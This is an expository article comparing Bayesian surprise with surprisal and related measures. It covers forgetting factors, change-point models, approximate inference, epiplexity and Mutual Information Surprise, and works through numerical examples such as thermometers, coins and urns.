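If a detector has averaged 10 counts per video frame for 10,000 frames and then registers 30, the Bayesian surprise is only 0.002 nats. If the rate had permanently changed to 30, the observer's estimate would take another 10,000 frames to reach 20, halfway to the new rate. The update rule assumes that the rate never changes, and such slow learning would be reasonable if that were true. But the scene in front of a camera changes as clouds cover the sun or traffic starts and stops, so data from an hour ago may no longer be relevant.

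A common remedy is a *forgetting factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies both α and β before each update. This leaves the estimated rate unchanged but makes the observer less sure of it. JeVois' *Surprise-based surveillance camera*, a tutorial for a small programmable camera, uses a factor of 0.95. With that factor, β levels off at 1/(1−0.95) = 20, so the observer is never more confident than one that has seen only 20 frames. The jump from 10 counts to 30 now gives a surprise of 0.90 nats however long the camera has been running, compared with 0.0006 nats for another frame with 10 counts. The estimate moves halfway to a new rate in about 14 frames.

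The camera calculates a surprise value like this for every pixel in several maps of color, motion and other features, and saves a clip when the largest value crosses a threshold. In a test on an hour of mostly uneventful video, it saved six clips of about 12 seconds each. Five showed a passing boat or bird, and one was a false alarm.

The drawback of forgetting is that noise never stops causing some surprise. For a detector whose true rate is constant, a forgetting factor of 0.95 keeps the average surprise at about 0.025 nats per frame, the level an observer without forgetting would reach after 20 frames. A factor of 0.5 keeps it at roughly 0.25 nats per frame. Whoever sets the factor has to guess how quickly the world changes.

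Some evidence suggests that the brain discounts old observations in a similar way. In *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, Gijsen, Grundei and colleagues (2021) recorded electrical brain activity in 40 people who received weak and strong pulses at the wrist. The pattern of pulses occasionally switched between two regimes. A simulated learner that gradually discounted old pulses matched the recordings better than one that estimated which regime was in force. The review *The Somatosensory Mismatch Negativity* reports that an earlier experiment by Ostwald and colleagues also favored a Bayesian observer that forgets.

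A forgetting factor discards old data at the same rate whether or not anything has happened. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an alternative for worlds that change abruptly. Their observer assumes that at each step there is a small probability p_c that the world has drawn a new θ from the original prior. The exact posterior is then a weighted mixture of two beliefs: the current belief updated as usual, and the original prior updated with the new observation alone. The weight of the second, the "reset" belief, is

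γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p_c/(1−p_c)

and S is the probability of the observation under the original prior divided by its probability under current beliefs. With p_c = 0.01, an observation that both beliefs predict equally well gets a reset weight of 1%. One that the original prior makes 99 times more probable gets a weight of 50%. The observer can therefore keep a long memory in quiet periods and lose much of it in one step when the data stop fitting.

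*Confidence-corrected surprise* changes the measure of surprise and leaves the belief update unchanged. *Mutual Information Surprise* describes it as a comparison between the observer's current belief and that of a naive learner who started from a flat prior. Under this measure, a contrary observation is more surprising when the observer is more confident, whereas under ordinary Bayesian surprise it is less surprising.

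### When there is no exact formula

Exact computation is already awkward for the change-point observer. Her belief is a mixture with one component for each time the last change might have happened, so the mixture grows with every observation. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (2019) develops three ways to approximate it. One replaces the mixture with a single distribution, and the other two follow a limited number of possible histories. In most other problems, such as learning the weights of a neural network, the posterior has no simple form even after one observation.

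With one or two unknown quantities, a grid is usually good enough. The observer divides the range of each quantity into, say, 100 values and sums over all the combinations. Ten quantities would need 100^10 = 10^20 combinations, which is too many to sum. Baldi expected that the general case would need Monte Carlo methods, which replace the full set of hypotheses with a random sample.

In the simplest sampling method, the observer draws M hypotheses from the prior, each with weight 1/M, and then reweights them in proportion to the likelihood of the observation under each one. The relative entropy of the new weights with respect to the old ones estimates Bayesian surprise. The estimate converges to the true value as M grows, but it can never exceed log M. With 1,000 samples, it can't go above 9.97 bits, even if the true value is 20. The method is least reliable for very surprising observations,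 because the hypotheses that would explain them are probably missing from the sample.

Repeated updates also gradually concentrate the weight on a few samples. If only one sample has any weight left, the observer's beliefs can no longer change, so her surprise is zero whatever data she sees next. Practitioners deal with this by regularly drawing new samples near those that still have weight. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample directly from the posterior, which makes better use of the samples, but the observer must then estimate p(x) separately to compute the surprise.

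*Variational* methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q, often a normal distribution that treats every parameter as independent. An optimizer adjusts q to minimize a quantity known as the *free energy*:

free energy = KL(q‖prior) + average of −ln p(x|θ) under q = surprisal + KL(q‖posterior)

Surprisal does not depend on q, so lowering the free energy brings q closer to the posterior. If q equals the posterior, the last term is zero and, as *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* points out, the free energy is Bayesian surprise plus the inaccuracy term. Otherwise, KL(q‖prior) only approximates Bayesian surprise.

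A q of this kind is often too narrow. Suppose the data determine the sum of two parameters much more precisely than either one separately, so their correlation in a normal posterior is −0.9. The best q that treats them as independent gives each parameter only 19% of its true posterior variance. If the prior was broad, this overstates the surprise of the data so far by about 0.83 nats. Later data then produce too little surprise, because q is now the prior and is too narrow.

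The thermometer example shows how much the width of the belief affects surprise. After 100 readings, the correct variance is 0.01, and the reading of 23.0 °C gives 0.045 nats. If the approximate posterior has shrunk too fast and its variance is 0.002, the same reading gives 0.009 nats. If it has shrunk too slowly and its variance is 0.05, the reading gives 0.21 nats. Once the observer has plenty of data, her surprise is wrong by nearly the same proportion as the variance of her belief. She therefore misses real changes if her posterior shrinks too fast and keeps reacting to noise if it shrinks too slowly.

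An *ensemble* is a set of models, usually neural networks, trained separately from different random starting points or on different subsets of the data. Researchers treat the models as if they were a few samples from the posterior and use the differences between their forecasts to estimate the expected information gain, H(X) − H(X|Θ). For example, if one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit and each individual forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimated gain from a toss is 0.53 bits. If both give heads a probability of 0.5, the estimated gain is zero, as it should be when both models describe a fair coin.

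Ensembles are easy to build, but their spread may not match that of the true posterior. Models with the same design can make the same mistake where data are scarce, so the ensemble understates the uncertainty. They can also keep disagreeing where data are ample because training left them with different parameters. Exploring agents built from neural networks use both ensembles and variational methods, so they are subject to these errors. Some researchers avoid an explicit posterior by eliciting a language model's probabilities before and after giving it the evidence.

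The approximation may matter little for observations on which surprisal and Bayesian surprise agree anyway. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023) trained networks on videos of simple physical events and then showed them events that broke the laws of physics. The main analysis used surprisal. Repeating it with the KL divergence between the network's prior and posterior over its internal description of the scene changed the results only slightly. This was not a demanding test of whether the measures differ, because an object that hangs in the air without support is both improbable and a good reason to revise one's beliefs about the scene.

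Errors can also build up when each approximate posterior becomes the next prior. With exact updates and a fixed θ, the order of independent observations does not affect the final posterior, because the likelihoods multiply. *ab posteriori ad priori*, a 2007 post on an astrostatistics blog, describes a program whose results depended on the order in which users supplied datasets, because it approximated each posterior before passing it on. Its developers later corrected this. Running the same data in a different order is therefore an easy way to test an approximation, unless the method has a forgetting factor, which makes order matter by design.

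## How does the answer depend on the hypotheses the observer considers?

The more finely an observer divides the possibilities, the more of an observation's surprisal counts as a change in her beliefs. If her hypotheses are detailed enough to determine what she will observe, Bayesian surprise equals surprisal, even when she observes random static. Coarser hypotheses can lower this value but never raise it. If all her hypotheses are wrong, her beliefs can stop changing even though she keeps making bad predictions.

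### Hypotheses that settle the data

Suppose an observer divides her belief among complete states of the world, each detailed enough to determine whether some event E happens. When she learns that E happened, she drops every state in which it didn't. E was certain in each of the remaining states, so it favors none of them over the others, and she scales them all up by the same factor until they add up to 1. Their total used to be P(E), so the factor is 1/P(E):

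p(ω|E) / p(ω) = 1 / P(E), for every state ω in which E happens

Bayesian surprise is the average of the logarithm of this ratio under the posterior. The ratio is the same for every surviving state, so the average is just

Bayesian surprise = log [1 / P(E)] = −log P(E) = surprisal

The inaccuracy term is zero, because every surviving state gave E a probability of 1.

For the coin that may have two heads, a complete state specifies both the kind of coin and how it will land.

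| State | Before the toss | After heads |
|---|---|---|
| Two-headed coin, lands heads | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Fair coin, lands heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Fair coin, lands tails | 1/4 | 0 |

The probability of each surviving state grows by a factor of 4/3, so the Bayesian surprise is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, the same as the surprisal. For an observer who only asks which coin it is, the same toss has a Bayesian surprise of 0.082 bits.

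Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, used this result to connect two accounts of why some words are harder to process than others. In the first, a reader considers many interpretations of a sentence at once, and a word is harder the more it makes her shift her belief among them. In the second, which John Hale proposed in 2001, a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. Levy measured the shift by the relative entropy of the new beliefs with respect to the old ones, and proved that the two accounts then make identical predictions.

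The proof depends on what counts as an interpretation. Each of Levy's "complete structures" contains the whole sentence, including the words the reader has not reached yet, and an analysis of it. The next word therefore eliminates every structure with a different word in that position and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor.

For example, suppose a reader has read "The girl saw the boy with a" and expects one of three continuations. She gives a probability of 0.3 to "telescope" with the girl looking through it, 0.1 to "telescope" with the boy holding it, and 0.6 to "kite", which only the boy could have. The word "telescope" therefore has a probability of 0.4 and a surprisal of 1.32 bits. Reading it multiplies the probabilities of the first two continuations by 2.5, to 0.75 and 0.25, so the Bayesian surprise is log₂ 2.5, which is also 1.32 bits.

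Levy pointed out that two grammars predict the same difficulty if they assign the same probabilities to words, however different their structures are. A researcher can therefore test the theory without first settling which grammar readers have in their heads, but can't use reading times that follow surprisal to determine which of the two is right.

The equality also requires that nothing outside the sentence changes when the word arrives. If a listener sees the boy pick up a telescope just as she hears the word, the probabilities of the surviving structures no longer all grow by the same factor.

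### Grouping hypotheses together

The reader may only want to know who has the telescope. She then adds up the probabilities of the structures that agree on this. The probability that the girl has it rises from 0.3 before the word to 0.75 after it, and the probability that the boy has it falls from 0.7 to 0.25. The Bayesian surprise over these two groups is 0.62 bits, less than half of the 1.32 bits over complete structures.

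Grouping can never raise Bayesian surprise. The probability of a hypothesis θ is the probability of its group g times the probability of θ within that group. The ratio of posterior to prior therefore splits into a ratio for the group and a ratio within it, and taking the average logarithm gives

surprise over hypotheses = surprise over groups + Σ p(g|x) KL(p(θ|g,x)‖p(θ|g)), summing over groups

The last term is an average of relative entropies, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the observation does not change the odds within any surviving group.

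Applying this to complete states of the world, grouped by hypothesis, gives the decomposition of surprisal again. The left side is surprisal and the surprise over groups is ordinary Bayesian surprise, so the last term must be the inaccuracy term. For example, the fair-coin group contains one state in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. When the coin lands heads, belief in the first state rises from 1/2 to 1 within the group, which is a surprise of 1 bit. The group has a posterior weight of 1/3, so the inaccuracy term for heads is 0.333 bits.

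So the inaccuracy term is also a change of belief, but about details that the observer's hypotheses of interest do not specify. "Noise" here means variation in those details. A viewer with a separate hypothesis for every possible frame of static would get 307,200 bits of Bayesian surprise from each frame. But she would learn nothing that helped her predict the next frame, because its pixels are independent of the last one's. This is a good reason to choose hypotheses that apply to many observations, such as hypotheses about what kind of signal the television is receiving.

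Grouping can also change which of two observations is more surprising. Zarcone and colleagues imagine a viewer who knows no English and can't tell CNN from the BBC, so she groups both as channels she doesn't understand. Suppose she and an English speaker turn on the same hotel television, which is usually tuned to CNN.

| What is on | Prior probability | Bayesian surprise, English speaker | Bayesian surprise, other viewer |
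|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.75 | 0.42 bits | 0.32 bits |
| BBC | 0.05 | 4.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| A channel in the local language | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |

The BBC is the most surprising channel for the English speaker, but for the other viewer it is no more surprising than CNN. Zarcone and colleagues suggest language learners are in a similar position. At first, a learner sorts what she hears into the categories of her native language and treats distinctions beyond her level much as a viewer treats static.

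An observer may also be unable to learn from data that she wants to understand. Suppose a general sends a one-bit message, 1 for "attack" and 0 for "retreat", and flips it if a secret random key bit is 1. An eavesdropper without the key intercepts a 1. The signal has 1 bit of surprisal, but both messages were equally likely to produce it, so she learns nothing about the general's plans. For an ally who has the key, the same signal has 1 bit of surprisal and 1 bit of Bayesian surprise. The eavesdropper does learn that two of the four combinations of message and key are impossible. If she steals the key later, she can use the old signal to work out the message.

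### What an observer with limited computing power can learn

The general's scheme needs a key as long as the message. Practical ciphers use a short key, often of 128 bits, for messages of any length. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and if the message is a long English text, probably only one of them will turn the intercepted signal into readable English. An observer who could try every key would therefore learn the message. Bayes' theorem assumes an observer like this, because it ignores how much computation is needed. No real eavesdropper can try that many keys, so the signal still looks like noise to them.

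Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset. They call it *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". To define it, they consider all the programs P that can assign a probability to any possible dataset, and generate random datasets with those probabilities, within a time limit T. They add the length of the program in bits, |P|, to the average surprisal of the data under that program. The sum is the number of bits it takes to send someone the program and then the data in a code based on it. P* is the program with the smallest sum:

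P* minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

epiplexity = |P*|

time-bounded entropy = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to her. For n tosses of a fair coin, a very short program that gives every sequence the same probability does as well as any other, so the epiplexity is tiny and the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts the data much better than any short one.

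The time limit matters most for pseudorandom numbers, which a computer produces by stretching a short random seed of k bits into a long output of n bits. The seed determines the output, so the output has at most k bits of Shannon entropy. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer restricted to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n), the output has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. If they do, such an observer can learn no more from pseudorandom static than from real static.

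They also trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next color from its own color and its two neighbors'. The models saw a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With rule 15, they soon predicted almost perfectly, and the data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy. With rule 30, they made no progress, so the data had maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, and anyone with the rule and enough time could calculate every answer exactly.

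Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area under the model's loss curve above its final level, where the loss is the surprisal of each new piece of data just before the model trains on it. The area is small if the model learns nothing or learns everything at once, and large if it keeps improving for a long time. They regard this as a heuristic and also give a stricter estimate, which adds up the relative entropies between a teacher model and a student trained on the teacher's output. The heuristic estimate is usually several times larger, but both methods tended to rank datasets alike in their experiments.

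Epiplexity resembles Bayesian surprise more closely than its definition suggests. Suppose an observer's prior gives each program P a weight of 2^(−|P|), where |P| is its length in bits, and the data make her certain of P*. Her Bayesian surprise is the relative entropy of her final belief from this prior, which is log₂ 2^|P*| = |P*| bits, the same as the epiplexity. Time-bounded entropy then corresponds to the inaccuracy term. The match is loose because real learners seldom become certain of a single program.

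An observer can compute epiplexity without listing hypotheses of interest, but the result doesn't show whether the structure in the data is useful for any particular purpose. It also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated price histories can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. The code plays the same role here as the ally's key. A learner who sees only the prices may have to discover how a crash spreads, for example through forced selling.

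### When every hypothesis is wrong

So far, one of the observer's hypotheses has always been true. Now suppose she has a large bag of balls and thinks it equally likely that 90% or 80% of them are white. In fact, 90% are black. She draws 20 balls, putting each one back, and 18 of them are black.

An observer draws balls, with replacement, from an urn in which 90% are black. She considers only two hypotheses, that 80% of the balls are white and that 90% are white, and starts out thinking them equally likely. A black ball is twice as probable under the 80% hypothesis, so each one doubles the odds in its favor. After 20 draws, 18 of them black, these odds are about 207,000 to 1. From then on her beliefs hardly change, so her Bayesian surprise is almost zero. But she still expects only 20% of the balls to be black, so each black ball has a surprisal of 2.32 bits. Her surprisal averages 2.12 bits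 per ball, whereas it would average 0.72 bits if 80% of the balls were white.

Bayes' theorem only compares the hypotheses the observer considers with one another. If none of them is true, belief normally settles on the one that predicts the data best, and Bayesian surprise fades just as it does for an observer who has found the true hypothesis.

A "stubborn" observer, who has become too sure of one hypothesis, can have a similar problem even if another hypothesis on her list is correct. *Mutual Information Surprise* gives the example of the physicist Samuel Ting's discovery of the J particle, which lived unusually long for its class. The paper argues that this one observation would barely have shifted scientists' beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small, making the discovery seem unimportant.

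That is true if the hypotheses concern only the typical lifetime of such particles. But physicists were also considering whether there was a fourth kind of quark, and the J particle turned out to contain one. An observer who included that hypothesis would have had a large Bayesian surprise. The example is therefore better evidence of the danger of considering too few hypotheses than of the danger of a posterior that has become hard to change.

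### Checking forecasts against the data

An observer can use surprisal to detect that all her hypotheses are wrong, because surprisal depends on how well they predict the data, not on which of them predicts best. But high surprisal alone doesn't show that they are wrong, since static has high surprisal even for someone with a correct model of it. The observer has to compare the surprisal she gets with the surprisal she should expect if her model is right.

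Statisticians use a *prior predictive check* to test whether a model fits the data. The observer first picks a *test statistic*, a number that summarizes the data, such as the count of black balls. She then simulates many datasets, each time drawing a hypothesis from her prior and then drawing data from that hypothesis. Finally, she compares the statistic for the real data with its values in the simulated datasets. If almost none of the simulated values are as extreme, something in her model is probably wrong.

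Under the model for the bag of balls, the probability of 18 or more black balls in 20 draws is about 1 in 60 billion. Using the surprisal of the whole sequence as the test statistic would give the same result, because in this model more black balls always mean more surprisal. The same check gives a viewer who expects static no reason to doubt that model, because every frame has exactly the surprisal it predicts, 307,200 bits.

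However, surprisal is not always a good test statistic. Suppose an observer is certain that a coin is fair, and 20 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. Her surprisal is 20 bits, but it would be the same for any other sequence, so a check based on surprisal could never count against her belief. Her Bayesian surprise doesn't help either, because her certainty keeps it at zero. She would have to measure something else, such as the number of switches between heads and tails. A fair coin switches at all 19 opportunities in only one of every 524,288 sets of 20 tosses, on average.

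*Mutual Information Surprise* reviews a simpler correction, called *residual information surprise*. It is the surprisal of the actual outcome minus that of the most probable outcome, so it is zero whenever all outcomes are equally likely. The correction removes the false alarm for static, but also gives zero for the alternating coin.

The observer should choose her test statistic before she looks at the data. Any sequence is remarkable in some respect, if only because it is that exact sequence, so if she could choose the statistic afterwards, she could reject any model. Maguire and colleagues measured surprise by the number of bits that the shortest program for a sequence saves, a statistic that covers every pattern a computer could detect. Finzi and colleagues explain that a truly random sequence allows a saving of c bits or more with probability less than 2^(−c). No algorithm can find the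 shortest program in general, so in practice people use ordinary compression or pick a statistic by hand.

A failed check shows that the model is wrong but not what to replace it with. The observer can prepare for this by adding a vague hypothesis to her list, so that a failure of her forasts would show up as a change of belief. For the bag, she could give a probability of 1/1000 to the hypothesis that the share of white balls is anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. After 18 black balls in 20 draws, she would assign nearly all her probability to this hypothesis, for a Bayesian surprise of about 10 bits.

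### Bayes factor surprise and confidence-corrected surprise

Several researchers have tried to build the alarm into the measure of surprise. *Bayes factor surprise*, which is meant for a world that occasionally changes, is the ratio S that sets how far the change-point observer resets her beliefs:

Bayes factor surprise = p(x under the original prior) / p(x under current beliefs)

*Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* gives the example of a friend who crosses a river every day to meet you at a coffee shop. Her arrival times vary around a stable average until a new bridge opens and she starts coming earlier. You can infer from her arrival times alone that something has changed, because the new times fit your original, broad expectations better than your current, precise ones.

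Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the natural logarithm of this ratio is the observation's surprisal under current beliefs minus its surprisal under the original prior, both in nats. If the original prior made all observations equally likely, surprisal under that prior is constant, so Bayes factor surprise ranks observations in the same order as surprisal under current beliefs. The original prior met this condition in 11 of the 13 experimental designs they compare, so most of those experiments could not have distinguished the two measures.

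*Confidence-corrected surprise* comes from Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*. They argued that an observation can be unlikely without being unexpected. A driver at a shopping mall is not surprised to park beside a green BMW with a 5 in its license plate, because she had no expectation about the car. In their formula, the naive learner with the flat prior has seen only this observation:

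confidence-corrected surprise = KL(current beliefs‖flat-prior posterior)

In one of their examples, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will be the next chief executive. Suppose each colleague considers four hypotheses, each of which gives a different candidate a 97% chance and the others 1% each. Anna puts 3/4 of her belief on the first candidate's hypothesis and 1/4 on the second's. Carl spreads his belief evenly across all four. Both give the second candidate a probability of 1/4. If the second candidate wins, they have the same surprisal, 2 bits, and the same Bayesian surprise, 1.76 bits, but the confidence-corrected surprise is 4.18 bits for Anna and 2.99 bits for Carl.

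The difference is due entirely to Anna's confidence, which Faraji and colleagues define as the negative entropy of her beliefs. For a world that doesn't change, Modirshanechi and colleagues write the measure as a sum:

confidence-corrected surprise = surprisal + KL(prior‖posterior) + confidence − a term that does not depend on current beliefs

The second term is Bayesian surprise with the prior and posterior swapped. One practical advantage of the original formula is that the observer can calculate it before updating her beliefs, because it doesn't require her posterior.

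In the thermometer example, the observer has averaged 100 readings and believes the temperature is 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. Suppose her original prior was much vaguer, with a standard deviation of 10 °C.

| Next reading | Surprisal above that of a 20 °C reading | Bayesian surprise | Bayes factor surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0 | almost 0 | 0.1 | 1.8 nats |
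| 23 °C | 4.5 nats | 0.04 nats | 8 | 6.3 nats |
| 25 °C | 12.4 nats | 0.12 nats | 21,000 | 14.3 nats |

Both newer measures are high for a reading of 25 °C, even though the observer's confidence keeps her Bayesian surprise low. Bayes factor surprise is easier to interpret. If the temperature has a 1% chance of changing at each step, a reading of 23 °C gives an 8% probability that it has just changed, and a reading of 25 °C gives more than 99%. But the calculation allows only for a real change in temperature, so if a loose wire in the thermometer sometimes produces a false reading, the observer will mistake the fault for a change in the room.

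Confidence-corrected surprise has no fixed zero point. After 10,000 readings instead of 100, an ordinary reading of 20 °C would score 4.1 nats only because the observer is more confident. An alarm set at 4 nats would work well at first and then go off at every reading. The flat prior is also not fully neutral, because it depends on the choice of variable. For example, a prior that is flat over the width of a square is not flat over its area. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest using the observer's original prior instead.

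Neither measure helps with the bag of balls. Once the observer is practically certain that 80% are white, her scores for the next ball are as follows.

| Next ball | Surprisal | Bayes factor surprise | Confidence-corrected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.32 bits | 0.75 | 0.58 bits |
| White | 0.32 bits | 1.06 | 1.09 bits |

The black balls should worry her, but both measures give them the lower score. A black ball supports "80% white" over "90% white", so among the hypotheses she considers, it agrees with her current belief. Faraji and colleagues motivated their measure by pointing out that our models of the world are "simplistic and wrong". Their measure can correct an observer who has dismissed a good hypothesis too firmly, but not one who never considered a good hypothesis.

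### Mutual Information Surprise

*Mutual Information Surprise*, which appeared in the INFORMS Journal on Data Science in August 2026, does without a list of hypotheses. It applies to systems with an input and an output, such as the location of a sensor and the pollution it records there. The measure, which shares the paper's name, is the change in the estimated mutual information between inputs and outputs when m new observations join n old ones:

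Mutual Information Surprise = Î(n+m) − Î(n)

Here mutual information measures how much knowing the input helps forecast the output, not how much knowing the true hypothesis would help. The paper calls a large increase "enlightenment" and a decrease "frustration". Researchers estimate mutual information, written Î, by sorting the data into bins, adding the entropies of the inputs and outputs, and subtracting the entropy of the input–output pairs.

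The paper also derives limits within which the measure should stay, with probability at least 1−ρ, if the true mutual information has not changed:

log(n+m) − log n ± √(2m log(2/ρ)) × log(n+m)/(n+m)

If every input and every output in the data is different, all three entropies in the first part of this formula equal log n, so the estimated mutual information is also log n. The estimate is the same whether the outputs depend perfectly on the inputs or are pure noise. It is therefore useful only when values recur, and wider bins make them recur more often.

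When observations far outnumber the possible outputs, the paper replaces the first part with a smaller correction, but the limits are still wide. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones, ten possible outputs and ρ = 0.1, the estimate has to fall by 0.42 nats or rise by 0.45 to trigger an alarm, even though the largest possible mutual information is only 2.3 nats.

The measure behaved as its designers intended in simulations of a system that returned the last digit of a whole number. The observer started with 100 examples between 0 and 30. The measure stayed within its limits when she moved on to larger numbers. It fell below them when she sampled the same number 100 times or when random digits replaced the correct outputs. It rose above them when the system began to produce outputs it had never produced before.

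Surprisal and the quantity labeled "Bayesian surprise" fluctuated in these tests without a clear pattern. That quantity was *postdictive surprise*, the relative entropy between the observer's forecasts of the output before and after an update. The tests therefore don't show how a direct measure of change in her beliefs about the system would have performed.

A second experiment simulated ten mobile sensors mapping pollution that spread with the wind, with a new source appearing every 50 time steps. When the measure went outside its limits, the system either changed how widely it explored, or split its data into an old and a new process and later discarded one of them. This policy reduced the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. Without it, the same methods did worse even with two and a half times as many measurements.

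The paper also tested an alarm that added up the surprisals of successive observations and discarded the old data when the total passed 2.3 nats. It went off constantly and made the errors 3 to 37 times as large as with no alarm. This was a poor version of a predictive check because it did not compare the total with what the model would predict. Four tosses of a coin that the observer correctly believes to be fair have a total surprisal of 2.8 nats, which is enough to set off the alarm. The experiment did not combine the data-splitting policy with a properly calibrated check, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new measure and how much from the policy.

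Mutual Information Surprise also depends on where the observer chooses to sample, as the test with the repeated number shows. The paper deals with this by checking whether the inputs, the outputs or the relation between them contributed most to the change. Some real changes don't count under its definition. If a system started adding 3 to every output, its outputs would be just as predictable from its inputs as before, so the true mutual information would be the same. The measure also can't respond to a single observation, because the policy needs at least two new ones. The J particle, which the paper used to criticize Bayesian surprise, would therefore not have triggered it until somebody had repeated the observation.

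## Is relative entropy the right measure of a change in belief?

Relative entropy is a well-supported measure of a change in belief, but not the only one. Itti and Baldi called their definition of surprise "the only consistent formulation under minimal axiomatic assumptions". Their argument shows that surprise should compare the prior with the posterior, but it leaves open how to measure the difference. Earlier work in information theory gives a better reason to choose relative entropy. It also identifies a drawback, which is that the surprises of successive observations don't add up to the surprise of all of them combined.

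### What the uniqueness claim establishes

Itti and Baldi start from a known result. If an observer's degrees of belief satisfy a few reasonable axioms, probabilities can represent them, and she has to revise them by Bayes' theorem. Itti and Baldi conclude that a consistent definition of surprise must involve probabilities and must compare the prior with the posterior.

Their next step, measuring surprise with relative entropy, does not follow from the axioms. They propose "some distance measure" between the prior and posterior, then choose relative entropy for its "well-known theoretical advantages". This separate choice is easier to see in the 2002 paper, where Baldi first defines surprise with an unspecified function d[prior, posterior] and then picks a particular d. Modirshanechi and colleagues also note that other distances would give similar measures.

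Even the first step assumes that surprise means the effect of data on beliefs. The axioms don't rule out surprisal, which also uses consistent probabilities and reflects the observer's expectations through the predictive probability.

The choice of measure can change which of two observations counts as more surprising. One simple alternative to relative entropy, *total variation*, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Suppose one person's belief that it will rain rises from 50% to 70%, and another's belief that she has a rare disease rises from 0.1% to 10%.

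| Change in belief | Total variation | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Rain: 50% to 70% | 0.20 | 0.12 bits |
| Disease: 0.1% to 10% | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |

Total variation measures change in percentage points, so by that measure the belief about rain changes more. Relative entropy depends on ratios, and the probability of the disease has risen a hundredfold. Both measures are zero when beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise, so choosing between them takes a further requirement.

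### Changing the description of the hypotheses

Itti and Baldi name only one advantage of relative entropy, which is that it does not depend on how the observer describes her hypotheses. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose widths are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 meter. An observer could describe her uncertainty about the next square by its width or by its area. Switching from width to area multiplies the prior and posterior densities at each point by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio, so the relative entropy stays the same.

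The surprisal of a continuous measurement has no such ratio. It uses a single density, which is why changing from meters to centimeters changed its value in the earlier example. The fall in the entropy of the observer's beliefs, which Lindley used, survives a change of units but not a change from width to area:

| What the observer learns | Bayesian surprise | Fall in entropy, using width | Fall in entropy, using area |
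|---|---|---|---|
| The width is above 0.5 m | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The width is below 0.5 m | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 1 bit in every column. But anyone who used the fall in entropy to score a single result would first have to decide whether width or area is the right variable for describing the squares.

Invariance still doesn't single out relative entropy, because total variation has it too, and so does relative entropy with the prior and posterior swapped.

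### A better argument for relative entropy

A stronger argument requires the measure's average over possible observations to equal the mutual information between data and hypotheses. Total variation does not meet this requirement.

Blachman (1968), in *The amount of information that y gives about X*, showed that no measure for a single observation keeps all the desirable properties of mutual information. If the measure must add up over successive observations, only one formula works. If it must never be negative, or must not depend on the choice of coordinates, only a different formula works, which Blachman considered more useful. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) reports that the additive measure is the fall in entropy and the non-negative one is relative entropy. The neuroscientists Michael DeWeese and Markus Meister proved similar results to Blachman's in 1999.

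The relation between the two formulas explains why:

fall in entropy = Bayesian surprise + Σ [p(θ|x) − p(θ)] log p(θ), summing over the hypotheses

The extra term is negative when belief moves toward hypotheses the observer had thought unlikely. It averages to zero because the average posterior is the prior. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, points out that any weighted mixture of the two measures therefore also has the correct average, so there are infinitely many candidates.

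Requiring the measure to be non-negative rules out all of them except relative entropy. If a small shift in belief is halved, relative entropy falls to about a quarter, but the extra term falls only to a half. For small enough shifts, the extra term is therefore larger in magnitude than relative entropy, and it is negative for shifts in one direction. The measure would then fall below zero, so the extra term must be left out.

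This uniqueness result assumes that the measure should average to mutual information. An observer who doesn't need that property could still choose total variation.

### Negative information

Suppose a detective is 90% sure that the butler committed a murder. A witness then gives the butler an alibi, and the detective's belief falls to 50%. Like the ten heads in a row, the alibi makes the detective less certain, so her information gain is −0.53 bits by Lindley's measure.

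Negative information is a sensible answer to the question of how much more certain the detective has become, although Baldi rejected the entropy difference as a measure of surprise because it can be negative. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that accepting negative values gives a measure that adds up over successive observations. Suppose the police then find a fingerprint that returns the detective's belief to 90%.

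| Evidence | Belief that the butler did it | Fall in entropy | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi | 90% to 50% | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Fingerprint | 50% to 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Sum of the two steps | | 0 bits | 1.27 bits |
| Both in a single report | 90% to 90% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

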